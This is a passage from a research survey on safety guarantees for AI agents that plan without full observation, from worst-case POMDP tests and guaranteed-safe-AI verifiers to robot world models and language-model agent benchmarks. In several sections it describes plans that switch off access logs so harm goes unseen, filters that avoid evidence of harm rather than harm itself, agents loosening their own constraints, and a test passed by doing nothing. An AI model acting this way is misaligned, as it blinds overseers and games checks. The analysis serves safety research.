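All these methods vary the probabilities within a fixed list of states. Suppose the pipe can also crack, and no model in the set includes cracks. Cooling water escapes through a crack even when the valve is closed, but a closed valve is safe in every model. If 2% of pipes are cracked, independently of the valve and its sensor, the chance of a leak after three "closed" readings can be as high as 2.8%, even though the plan meets its 1% limit in every model. Allowing for a wider range of sensor errors would make the agent more careful about the valve but would not account for cracks.

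A large enough uncertainty set can make up for some missing variables. For example, the state can leave out the broken wire that makes one reading repeat another if the set allows the reading probabilities to change after each observation. This works only when the missing variable acts through transitions and observations that the set already allows. It doesn't work for the crack, which changes which final states are safe, because no choice of probabilities can represent that change.

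The agent may also get no warning that the true model is missing from its set. A reading that every model rules out would reveal this, but a cracked pipe with a working valve sensor gives only ordinary readings.

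## What the guarantee would need for an open-ended AI plan, from 2024

An engineer who learns that pipes can crack can add cracks to the valve model. An AI agent's office work is harder to model because far more facts can matter and nobody has a full list of them. Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer records to a new system and retire the old one. The agent copies the records, checks the copy, switches the staff over and wipes the old disks. This could end badly if a few records are damaged, a forgotten program still reads the old database, or a lawsuit obliges the company to keep the originals.

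### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI systems with this kind of autonomy should come with quantitative safety guarantees. In the proposed design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification. The verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The AI that proposes the plan can remain a black box, because its proposals take effect only if the verifier approves them.

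The formal definition in the paper's appendix is close to a robust POMDP, with a world model that returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action. The specification gives each policy a value between 0 and 1, and a policy is acceptable if its value falls in a permitted range. Both the worst-case terminal constraint and the chance constraint fit this form.

The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check all of them. In the migration, the plan would then have to end safely whichever files an employee opened and whichever warnings they ignored. Schweppe likewise gave disturbances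 limits but no probabilities.

A 2024 position paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and calls for at least level 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked. World models range from a trained black-box simulator at level 1 to models verified against the laws of physics at level 4. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test a working system.

### Caution across theories

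A system that learns its world model can't be sure which model is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on harm for this case. The system considers many theories, each of which predicts both the observations and the probability that an action causes harm. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each theory as data arrive. The system relies on the most pessimistic theory that the data still support, because if it averaged the predictions, several wrong theories could outweigh the right one.

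To decide which theories those are, the system ranks them from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Let p be the probability that the true theory had at the start. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory on the list

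In the proof, the inverse of the true theory's probability never rises on average, so the chance that the theory's probability ever falls to δp is at most δ. As long as the theory's probability stays above δp, it is also above α, and the theory stays on the list.

In the valve example, "closed" and "stuck" can serve as the two theories, with α set to 0.00005. If the agent leaves the second valve open, a leak is certain under the "stuck" theory, so the bound is 100% while that theory is on the list. The probability of "stuck" is 0.013% after three "closed" readings and 0.0014% after four, which is below α, so the theory leaves the list and the bound falls to zero. If the valve is stuck, the chance that the system ever drops the right theory is at most about 0.05%. The worst-case test would have rejected the plan after any number of readings.

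Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent samples from a fixed distribution. The system multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. Once the true theory is the most probable, the system picks a different one only if it predicts more harm, so the bound holds. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed to reach that point, and the independence assumption fails for an agent whose actions change what it observes.

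Both results require the true theory to be among the candidates, a weakness they share with uncertainty sets. They also assume exact probabilities, although a practical system would estimate them with a neural network. Finally, they require a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

In the paper's experiment, an agent plays a toy game in which it picks among ten options to earn points. An explosion ends the game if a single payoff is too high. There are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the system rejected almost every action, and the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories. The bound seems too cautious to be useful in this game at the settings where the theorem gives a strong guarantee.

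If the system rejects every action, the game ends without harm, but an agent that stops halfway through a migration may leave the staff without a working system.

### Five conditions, applied to the migration

The guarantees of control theory and POMDP planning rest on five conditions:

- The set of possible states contains the true one.
- The planner knows which observations each state can produce.
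- Someone has defined which states are unsafe.
- The plan can reach a set of states in which the system stays safe.
- The plan has a last step.

Suppose a tax report reads the old database once a year, but nobody has listed the report as a program that uses it. If the model includes only the listed programs, the plan passes and the report fails next spring. The planner can over-approximate by allowing for unlisted programs of every kind, but then wiping the disks is unsafe in at least one possible state.

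To rule out such programs, the agent can look at the access log. Thirty days without any access would rule out a program that runs every week, but not one that runs every year. Checking the copy is similarly inconclusive if the agent only samples it. If 200 of two million records are damaged, a random sample of 1,000 misses all of them about 90% of the time. To rule out damage, the agent has to compare every record, using a comparison program that works correctly.

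"Unsafe" is hard to define because the company may have a duty to keep some records and delete others. A proxy such as matching record counts is easy to check, but an agent could satisfy it by adding blank records. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a causal definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and another action would have led to a better one. They call this a starting point, because someone still has to choose the default and trace the consequences through a complex model.

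A natural safe end state keeps the old system intact and read-only beside the new one, so staff can go back to it. Like the drone's hover, this doesn't last forever. The old copy goes out of date as people enter new records, and eventually nobody remembers how to run it. It also leaves the job unfinished, because the company asked the agent to retire the old system. Wiping the disks would finish the job, but nobody could undo it.

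The agent can formally meet the last condition by stopping after a week, but the tax report still fails months later. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An error rate of 0.1% per hour gives a lower bound of 84.5% over a week and 0.02% over a year. The formula requires the limit ε to hold at each step, given that the model has been right so far. The forgotten report fits the formula poorly because the model was wrong about it from the beginning.

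### Enough for the task, too little for safety

An agent on a long job usually works from a summary of what has happened so far. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, distinguishes a summary sufficient for the task from one sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact the agent needs to choose a safe action.

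Suppose that any program that still needs the old system would have connected to it by now. Wiping the system is then safe if the log shows no connections, but not if it shows a single connection from an unknown program. The summary "all records copied, staff switched over, wipe pending" describes both cases. It contains enough information to finish the job, but an agent that sees only this summary has to treat the two cases alike.

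The set of possible states is sufficient for a terminal constraint, as Bertsekas and Rhodes showed for target sets. A summary learned by predicting rewards may omit information that the constraint needs. The survey identifies this risk in models such as MuZero, a game-playing system that learns only what it needs to choose high-scoring moves.

The survey also proposes judging a model's errors by their effect on decisions. An error is "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans are feasible or how they rank. The single connection is one line in a long log, so a model that misses it can still have excellent average accuracy, but the error is decision-critical because that line determines whether the agent may wipe the disks.

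### When every plan fails

Suppose thieves may have copied the customer records last year. The logs from that period no longer exist, so the agent can't find out whether they did, and it can't get the copies back. If a state in which thieves hold customer records counts as unsafe, every plan fails the worst-case test.

The proof is short. Let s be a possible state that is unsafe and remains so whatever the agent does.

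- If s is the true state, every plan ends in an unsafe state.
- The set of possible states always contains the true state, so in that case it contains an unsafe state at the end.
- The constraint has to hold at the end of every run that could occur, so the plan fails.

Doing nothing is also a plan, and it fails for the same reason.

This argument holds whether or not the agent can detect the theft. Detection would let a run end well only if the agent proves that no theft took place. Without detection, anything the agent observes could also have followed a theft, so the unsafe state remains possible at the end of every run.

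There may be no safe plan even when every danger has a remedy. Suppose either a court has ordered the company to keep certain records or a regulator has ordered it to delete them by tonight, and the agent can't find out which. Neither keeping nor deleting the records is safe in both cases. The controller that might have had to push either left or right had the same problem.

A chance constraint helps only if the unavoidable risk is below the limit. If there is a 3% chance that a theft has already happened, no plan can meet a 1% limit. A 5% limit leaves two percentage points for all the risks the agent adds.

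Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner also rejected every action, but it could recover by discarding the crashed particles. That fix doesn't work here, because a company that is still running may well have suffered a theft. The more of the world a model includes, the more likely it is that something in it has already gone wrong, so a worst-case test covering all of it will probably reject every action.

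### No worse than doing nothing

One way out is to hold the agent responsible only for what it makes worse. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a British research programme on guaranteed safety, gives as an example of a specification a limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". In a worst-case version, a plan π passes if

L(π, s, w) ≤ L(nothing, s, w) for every possible s and w

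Here L is the loss at the end, s is the starting state, and w is all the events outside the agent's control. Doing nothing passes because it makes the two sides equal, so at least one acceptable plan always exists.

The table shows how three plans for the migration end in four possible states.

| Possible state | Do nothing | Copy and keep the old system | Copy and wipe the old system |
|---|---|---|---|
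| Nothing is wrong | safe | safe | safe |
| A forgotten program reads the old records | safe | safe | unsafe |
| The old disks are about to fail | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Thieves already have the records | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

All three plans fail the worst-case test because of the possible theft. The comparison with inaction allows the agent to copy the records and keep the old system, but not to wipe it. A careful manager would probably make the same choice.

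The comparison also permits some bad behaviour, such as doing nothing when the agent knows that the disks are about to fail. Under the causal definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, with intact records as the default, doing nothing would count as harm because copying the records would have saved them.

A test that distinguishes only safe from unsafe states imposes no limit when inaction already ends in an unsafe state. If the agent finds proof of the theft, only the last row of the table is possible, and even a plan that publishes the records on the internet passes. Grading the loss would prevent this, since publication is worse than one theft, but the agent could still trade one loss for another of the same size. For example, if the failing disks would destroy 10,000 records, the agent may save those and destroy 10,000 others that belong to different customers.

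The comparison with inaction also depends on what other people do. If a contractor will wipe the disks tomorrow unless the agent does it today, the records are lost either way, so the agent may wipe them.

The designer also has to decide when inaction starts. If it starts before the plan begins, the planner has to track pairs of states, one actual and one hypothetical, which can turn n states into n² pairs. If it starts at the current moment, an agent that has already switched off the old system is compared with one that walks away at that point. Walking away may be so harmful that almost any other plan passes. An agent could therefore loosen its own constraint by first reaching a point at which stopping is dangerous.

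A probabilistic limit could apply either to the rise in the total probability of harm or to the probability that the agent makes things worse. Suppose a plan saves the records in 5% of cases, when they would otherwise have been lost, and destroys them in a different 5%, when they would otherwise have survived. The total probability of loss doesn't change, but the agent causes a loss in 5% of cases.

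### Plans that change their own evidence

Retiring the old system may involve switching off the service that writes its access log. The log then shows no connections, even if a program is still trying to connect. If the state includes whether the logging service is working, an empty log doesn't rule out that a program still needs the old system, so the agent still can't wipe the disks. If the state omits this, the agent wrongly concludes that nobody needs the old system. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search for plans that end with the belief that the old system is unused may find one that switches off the log.

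If the model is correct, interfering with a sensor can't make a danger look less likely on average. But a risk limit that applies at every belief can still reward an agent for not looking, just as the kitchen robot could have used its left hand if it had no sensor to check that hand. Suppose there is a 3% chance that some program still needs the old system, and the limit is 5%. A network log would show any failed attempts to connect after the wipe. In runs where one appears, the probability of harm rises to nearly 100%, so the plan breaks the limit. If the agent also disables the log, the probability stays at 3% and the plan passes. The worst-case test doesn't have this flaw, because extra observations can only remove possible states.

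A system that learns about harm from records faces a related problem. Bengio and colleagues compare a true theory, which predicts whether harm has occurred, with a rival that predicts whether anyone records harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't show which is true. If the recording fails, the rival fits better. Suppose the two theories start out equally probable and a serious loss leaves no record. If a blank record had a 1% chance under the true theory and a 100% chance under the rival, the rival is now a hundred times as probable as the true theory.

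The list of plausible theories offers some protection, because with a small enough α it very probably contains both theories until the recording first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the system can then reject the first action that would tamper with the records. But a small α also makes the system more cautious about everything else.

Researchers call a broader version of this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". An AI system may have worked out that a sensor is misleading, but its training rewards answers that people can check. It could report what it has inferred or predict what a person would conclude from the sensor. The two strategies give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't favour the honest one. Asking the agent whether anyone still uses the old system may therefore add little to the log. A second log on equipment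 that the agent can't change would be better evidence.

### Objections, replies and narrower plans

Critics doubt that anyone can meet these conditions outside closed systems. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. He also doubts that anyone can measure the starting state well enough. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

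In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches a partly unknown reality. He would rather spend the time listing specific threats and working out whether each is a real problem.

Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can include probabilities. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the temperature. For the same reason, she says, the model doesn't need complete data about the starting state.

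Set-based control supports her on this point, since Bertsekas and Rhodes needed only a set that contains the starting state. But fewer plans pass as the set grows, and the critics' best argument is that in open domains the set may grow until no plan passes. In Ammann's own example, to establish that a virus can't infect people, she would check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert DNA directly into human cells.

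A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. She doesn't claim in the post that this is feasible. She considers the approach suitable for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or outcomes that depend on what particular people do. So she and her critics disagree less about open-ended tasks than their titles suggest. The migration falls in between, because engineers can describe much of the software precisely but not how the staff use it.

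A guarantee may still be possible for part of such a task. Ammann describes a design in which a capable but untrusted controller runs only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier needs to check only about two steps ahead. In the migration, this rule would let the agent copy the records, test the copy and switch the staff over as long as the old system remains ready to take over, but it would not let the agent wipe the disks.

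Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. For the migration, the safe mode could be a hand-over to people. The agent would leave the old system read-only. After the next tax report has run, an administrator would decide whether to wipe it. The administrator may know no more about forgotten programs than the agent does, but can wait much longer to find out. For this to be safe, the administrator also needs a list of what the agent couldn't rule out and a way to go back to the old system.

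Dalrymple and colleagues, like Ammann, also want a monitor that switches to the backup when observations contradict the world model. This helps if those observations come before the harm, but a program that runs once a year may produce none until it fails.

There is still little practical evidence for guarantees in physical domains. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing Ammann's programme with £59 million and originally planned to demonstrate guaranteed AI in physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the director at the time, announced a broader set of verification tools and named a verified firewall as a likely first demonstration. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency later dropped a planned second funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, and prioritised cybersecurity.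 ARIA attributes these changes to unexpectedly fast AI progress, not to any failure of the method, and the existing projects are to run to completion.

Software is a more favourable domain for such guarantees. In an earlier American programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. AI is also making proofs easier to produce, as even Dickson expected. According to Ammann's thesis, trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. A faster prover would verify the migration plan sooner, but it wouldn't correct a model that omits the tax report.

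## Tests on learned world models and language-model agents, from 2025

A learned world model can omit a variable, just as an engineer can leave the tax report out of a hand-written model. The omission is harder to notice in a learned model because nobody wrote a list of its variables. Many robots now use a latent world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how actions will change it. A classifier then labels each latent state safe or unsafe. If the images don't show how hot a pan is, the latent state may not include the temperature, and then the planner can't represent uncertainty about it.

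Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a robot arm. They chose tasks where an ordinary colour camera misses something that matters for safety, then compared robots with and without a second sensor that detects it.

### When the model can't tell whether it is safe now

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. A thermal camera measures the temperature, but a colour camera shows only whether some of the wax has melted. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap because the observations don't reveal whether the situation is safe now.

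By default the arm left the pan on the hotplate, and a learned safety filter had to override this and lift the pan in time. The filter lifted it in all 20 trials with both cameras and in three with only the colour camera.

A related simulation suggests why. A vehicle overheats if it stays too long on a hot disc, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it leaves. The filter trained on those images learned to keep the vehicle on the disc, where the damage never shows. With thermal images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time. The filter trained on colour images avoided evidence of harm without preventing the harm, like the migration plan that switches off the access log.

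To detect such a gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation X reveals about a safety label Y:

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the ratio is the share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes. They estimate that colour images removed at least 22% of it and thermal images at least 80%. The colour camera looked much better when measured by accuracy, at 87% against 97% for the thermal camera, mainly because the wax was safe most of the time.

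Extra sensing helped even when the robot had it only in training. A third model received only colour images but was trained to reconstruct the thermal images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its images still revealed little about the current temperature (15% by the same measure). The model seems to have learned that lifting a pan cools it, but not when to lift it. The filter acted at roughly 67°C on average, with wide variation, compared with about 71°C for the filter with both cameras.

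### When the model can't see the failure coming

The second task was to tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, without spilling more than five grains. A colour camera easily detects a spill once it happens but can't show whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some indication of what is inside.

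The first diagnostic does not detect this problem, because colour images remove 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill has already happened. The second diagnostic runs the model forward for 16 steps without new observations and compares its predictions with the real outcomes. The colour-only model was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%, but when the two disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times as often.

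In 50 robot trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch made that mistake once.

Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set the predicted risk at which the robot must stop. From 50 recorded spills, they chose limits that should let through about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. The limit was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch. They tested each robot 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

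| Sensors | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the colour-only robot about as safe as the other, but the robot then refused 82% of harmless pours. It hardly distinguished the two bottles, because calibration corrects overconfidence but does not supply the missing information.

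Neither task has a terminal constraint in the strict sense. The wax filter learns which latent states it can keep safe. These states are a learned counterpart of an invariant set, but without a proof of invariance. The pouring robot checks about one second ahead and holds still if the check fails, which is safe because a bottle held still doesn't spill. The researchers trained the wax filter on imagined futures of about five seconds, so the study provides little evidence about long tasks. They also knew which variable was hidden, and they acknowledge that finding a missing one is harder in more complex surroundings.

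### What caution costs a language model

Most language-model agents plan in text and keep no explicit set of possible states. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when such agents guess at what they can't see. Their aggressive planner guesses every missing fact and plans all the way to the goal. Their conservative planner relies only on observed facts, so it usually plans as far as an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. Each new plan takes another call to the language model.

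In the first of two domains, Coin Collector, the agent must fetch a coin from a named room, one of nine, without a map. The 100 floor plans share some patterns, and the researchers gave some of the aggressive planners statistics about these patterns. For example, room 3 lies west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The second domain, adapted from the household benchmark ALFWorld, has five rooms, and common sense about where people keep things replaces the statistics.

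An attempt fails when the simulator rejects an action, such as a move through a wall. The figures below are averages per Coin Collector problem over three language models. Each model solved at least 99% of the problems with every planner listed.

| Planner | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.53 | 2.53 |
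| Hybrid that turns conservative after failures, with statistics | 1.05 | 2.87 |
| Hybrid that chooses for itself, with statistics | 1.39 | 2.48 |

For each failure it avoids, the conservative planner makes about 0.2 more calls than blind guessing and about 1.2 more than well-informed guessing. The figure is similar in the household tasks, where common sense informs the guesses, at 0.9 to 1.3 extra calls for the two models that ran the full set. Caution therefore requires few extra calls when an agent knows little about its surroundings, and a larger but still acceptable number when it knows more.

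Failures and calls both increased with distance to the coin. When the coin was two moves away, the aggressive planner without statistics failed 1.9 times per problem and the conservative one made 3.1 calls. At five or six moves, these figures rose to 4.2 failures and 6.6 calls.

A designer can adjust the first hybrid by changing how many failures make the agent cautious. The hybrid suits tasks where failures do little harm, but if the first failure is irreversible, the agent becomes cautious too late.

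The language models also treated the statistics almost as facts, most clearly in a variant where the model writes a formal description of the rooms and a classical planner solves it. The models tended to enter likely connections as certain, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put a connection back after seeing that it wasn't there. In effect, the agent plans for the most likely state, which is the weakest of the tests for an end state. Huang and colleagues computed the statistics from the same 100 problems, so the statistics were exact and the study doesn't measure how much inaccurate ones would hurt performance.

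Caution worked less well in this variant. On the household tasks, the conservative version with DeepSeek-Flash failed slightly more often than the aggressive one and made twice as many calls. The conservative version relies only on observed facts, and in Coin Collector about 96% of its failures came from an out-of-date record of the agent's own location.

The study imposes no terminal safety constraint. A plan succeeds if it reaches the goal, and "safety" means few rejected actions. A rejected action leaves the simulated world unchanged, whereas in the migration the computer would accept the command to wipe the disks. The experiments therefore show how many extra model calls caution requires, but not how much harm it prevents. They also included no coin more than six moves away.

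An action can succeed even when the assumption behind it is wrong. In a fifth of the aggressive planning rounds in Coin Collector, a move succeeded but led to a different room from the one in the plan. The agent continued with the plan, and nearly all of those plans failed later.

### A separate program for the belief

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) use an ordinary program, rather than the language model, to track the state by applying Bayes' rule to a supplied POMDP. At each step the language model receives the current belief and a fixed description of the task, then chooses an action. It never receives the log of past actions and observations, because two logs that lead to the same belief can differ in order or wording, and the model may respond to those differences.

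Four axioms define the design:

- The program can compute its new internal state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation.
- If two histories lead to the same internal state, they imply the same probabilities for the hidden state and the next observation.
- The internal state is a probability distribution over the hidden states.
- The agent chooses its action from that distribution alone.

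Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the Bayesian belief satisfies the first three axioms, and that any internal state satisfying the first two contains at least as much information as the belief. They also prove that Bayes' rule is the only correct way to update this belief. Because the belief is a sufficient statistic, hiding the log removes no information the language model needs, provided the POMDP is correct.

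The theorems don't guarantee good choices. In the tiger problem, an agent that always opened the door more likely to hide the tiger would satisfy all four axioms.

The experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may need less help. In the tiger problem, each reading is right 85% of the time, listening again costs 1, the right door earns 10 and the wrong door costs 100. By immediate reward, opening a door beats listening again only if

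10p − 100(1 − p) > −1

which means that the probability p of choosing the right door has to exceed 0.9. One reading gives 0.85, and two that agree give 0.97.

In 40 episodes, the agent with the engine listened 1.45 extra times on average and chose the right door 95% of the time. An agent that was given only the latest reading and one that summarised its beliefs in words both opened a door immediately and were each right 80% of the time. Strictly following the 0.9 rule would take 1.68 extra readings on average and succeed 97% of the time, so GPT-4o used the belief about as well as it could.

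The size of the advantage is uncertain. In a separate run of 25 episodes, the same set-up succeeded only 84% of the time. (The paper also describes the confidence interval for the engine's average reward as excluding zero, but it runs from −4.41 to 8.24.)

The second task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, each of which might be vulnerable. The three agents' rewards didn't differ clearly, though the agent that used words had the highest average. The engine's choices were more consistent than that agent's when different histories implied the same belief. The machines' hidden states stayed the same whatever the agent did, so this task didn't test the engine on hidden states that change. The paper's abstract reports gains over six alternatives on both tasks, but the researchers ran only two of the six for lack of budget, and they found a gain in reward only on the tiger problem.

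The engine tracks beliefs and imposes no terminal constraint, but one would be easy to add because another program could read the belief and add up the probability of the unsafe states. With a 5% limit on the risk of opening the wrong door, the agent would need two readings that agree. Under a worst-case constraint, it could never open a door, since no reading rules out either position of the tiger.

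The main obstacle to using the engine for open-ended work is that someone has to supply the states and all the probabilities. Fifty yes-or-no facts about the migration would give about 10¹⁵ states, far too many for the exact version the researchers tested. The engine alerts an operator if an observation is impossible under the model, but a forgotten tax report wouldn't trigger this warning.

### Memory that keeps several explanations

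In *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes the hypotheses itself, so nobody has to supply a POMDP. An ordinary agent memory might record several timeouts from an online service as "the service has failed". The agent then avoids the service and never finds out that it was only overloaded. The new system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a score for each. Supporting evidence of strength Δ changes a score p to

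p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

If the first timeout gives an explanation a score of 0.7 and each later timeout has a strength of 0.7, the score rises to 0.91 and then to 0.97. An observation that supports a rival explanation cuts the score to 0.25.

These scores are much less rigorous than the engine's probabilities. The language model estimates the strength of the evidence, and the scores of competing explanations don't have to add up to one. Liao and colleagues call them confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. The formula also counts ten timeouts from one outage as ten separate pieces of evidence. A 1% limit on these scores would therefore have no clear meaning.

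Keeping the alternatives did help agents perform tasks. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem succeeded 59.9% of the time with half the available memories, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory system and 22.4% for an agent without memory. On questions about long conversations, its average score was 42.4, against 41.0 for the best published rival. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a conventional memory.

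BeliefMem has no safety constraint, and each ALFWorld task ended within 50 steps. BeliefMem also stores only explanations that some observation has supported, whereas a worst-case test must consider every state that no observation has ruled out. For example, a program that hasn't yet accessed the old database may have left no evidence for BeliefMem to store.

### Checking the end state that the agent can't see

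*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that does test for hidden effects. It simulates a company's computer system in which 55 automated workflows and more than 4,000 business rules run in the background. In one example, an agent assigns a device to an employee and the system reports success. The employee now has more than three devices, so a hidden workflow lowers their security clearance. Some devices they already hold become off limits to them, so the agent has broken a rule without seeing any sign of it.

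Agents completed up to seven times as many tasks when given a log of every database change, so missing information caused many of the failures. But Gupta and colleagues point out that such logs are slow and expensive, and often require special access.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this benchmark that resembles a shield. Code checks each proposed action against company policy, then permits it, blocks it or requests more evidence. Between tasks, the system looks for changes that no reported effect explains, generates a hypothesis about which action caused them, and tests it in a fresh copy of the environment. It records a hidden rule only if the test supports it.

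A run counts as a safe success only if it reaches the goal and every action complies with policy in the true state of the database. In an impossible task, the agent has to recognise that it can't finish safely. With four language models, the system achieved safe success 5 to 15 percentage points more often than the best competing method. Of these studies, this one comes closest to enforcing safety on a language-model agent, but it constrains individual actions and doesn't require the plan to end in a set of safe states. Unlike a shield in the sense of Carr and colleagues, which tracks every possible state, the code checks only the recorded state, so a rule the system hasn't discovered can still make an approved action unsafe.

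Other benchmarks from 2026 inspect the final database instead of relying on the agent's report. *ClawsBench* (2026) compares the databases before and after each task, and *STAGE-Claw* (2026) also requires the agent to preserve relevant existing data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records in 507 cases with a reference and rejects side effects such as duplicates or changes to unrelated records.

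These checks catch damage that the agent didn't notice, but they cover only the state that occurred. An agent that wipes a database without checking whether anyone uses it will pass if nobody does. A worst-case terminal constraint would reject this plan, because the agent had no evidence that wiping the database was safe. The benchmarks also inspect the records only when the task ends, so they would miss later failures, such as a report that fails the following spring.

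An evaluator with full access to the database can still make mistakes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function replays the correct solution in the database and does not restore the state the agent left. The benchmark's own software was unaffected, but the researchers' test program read the database after the replay, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check until they fixed the fault.
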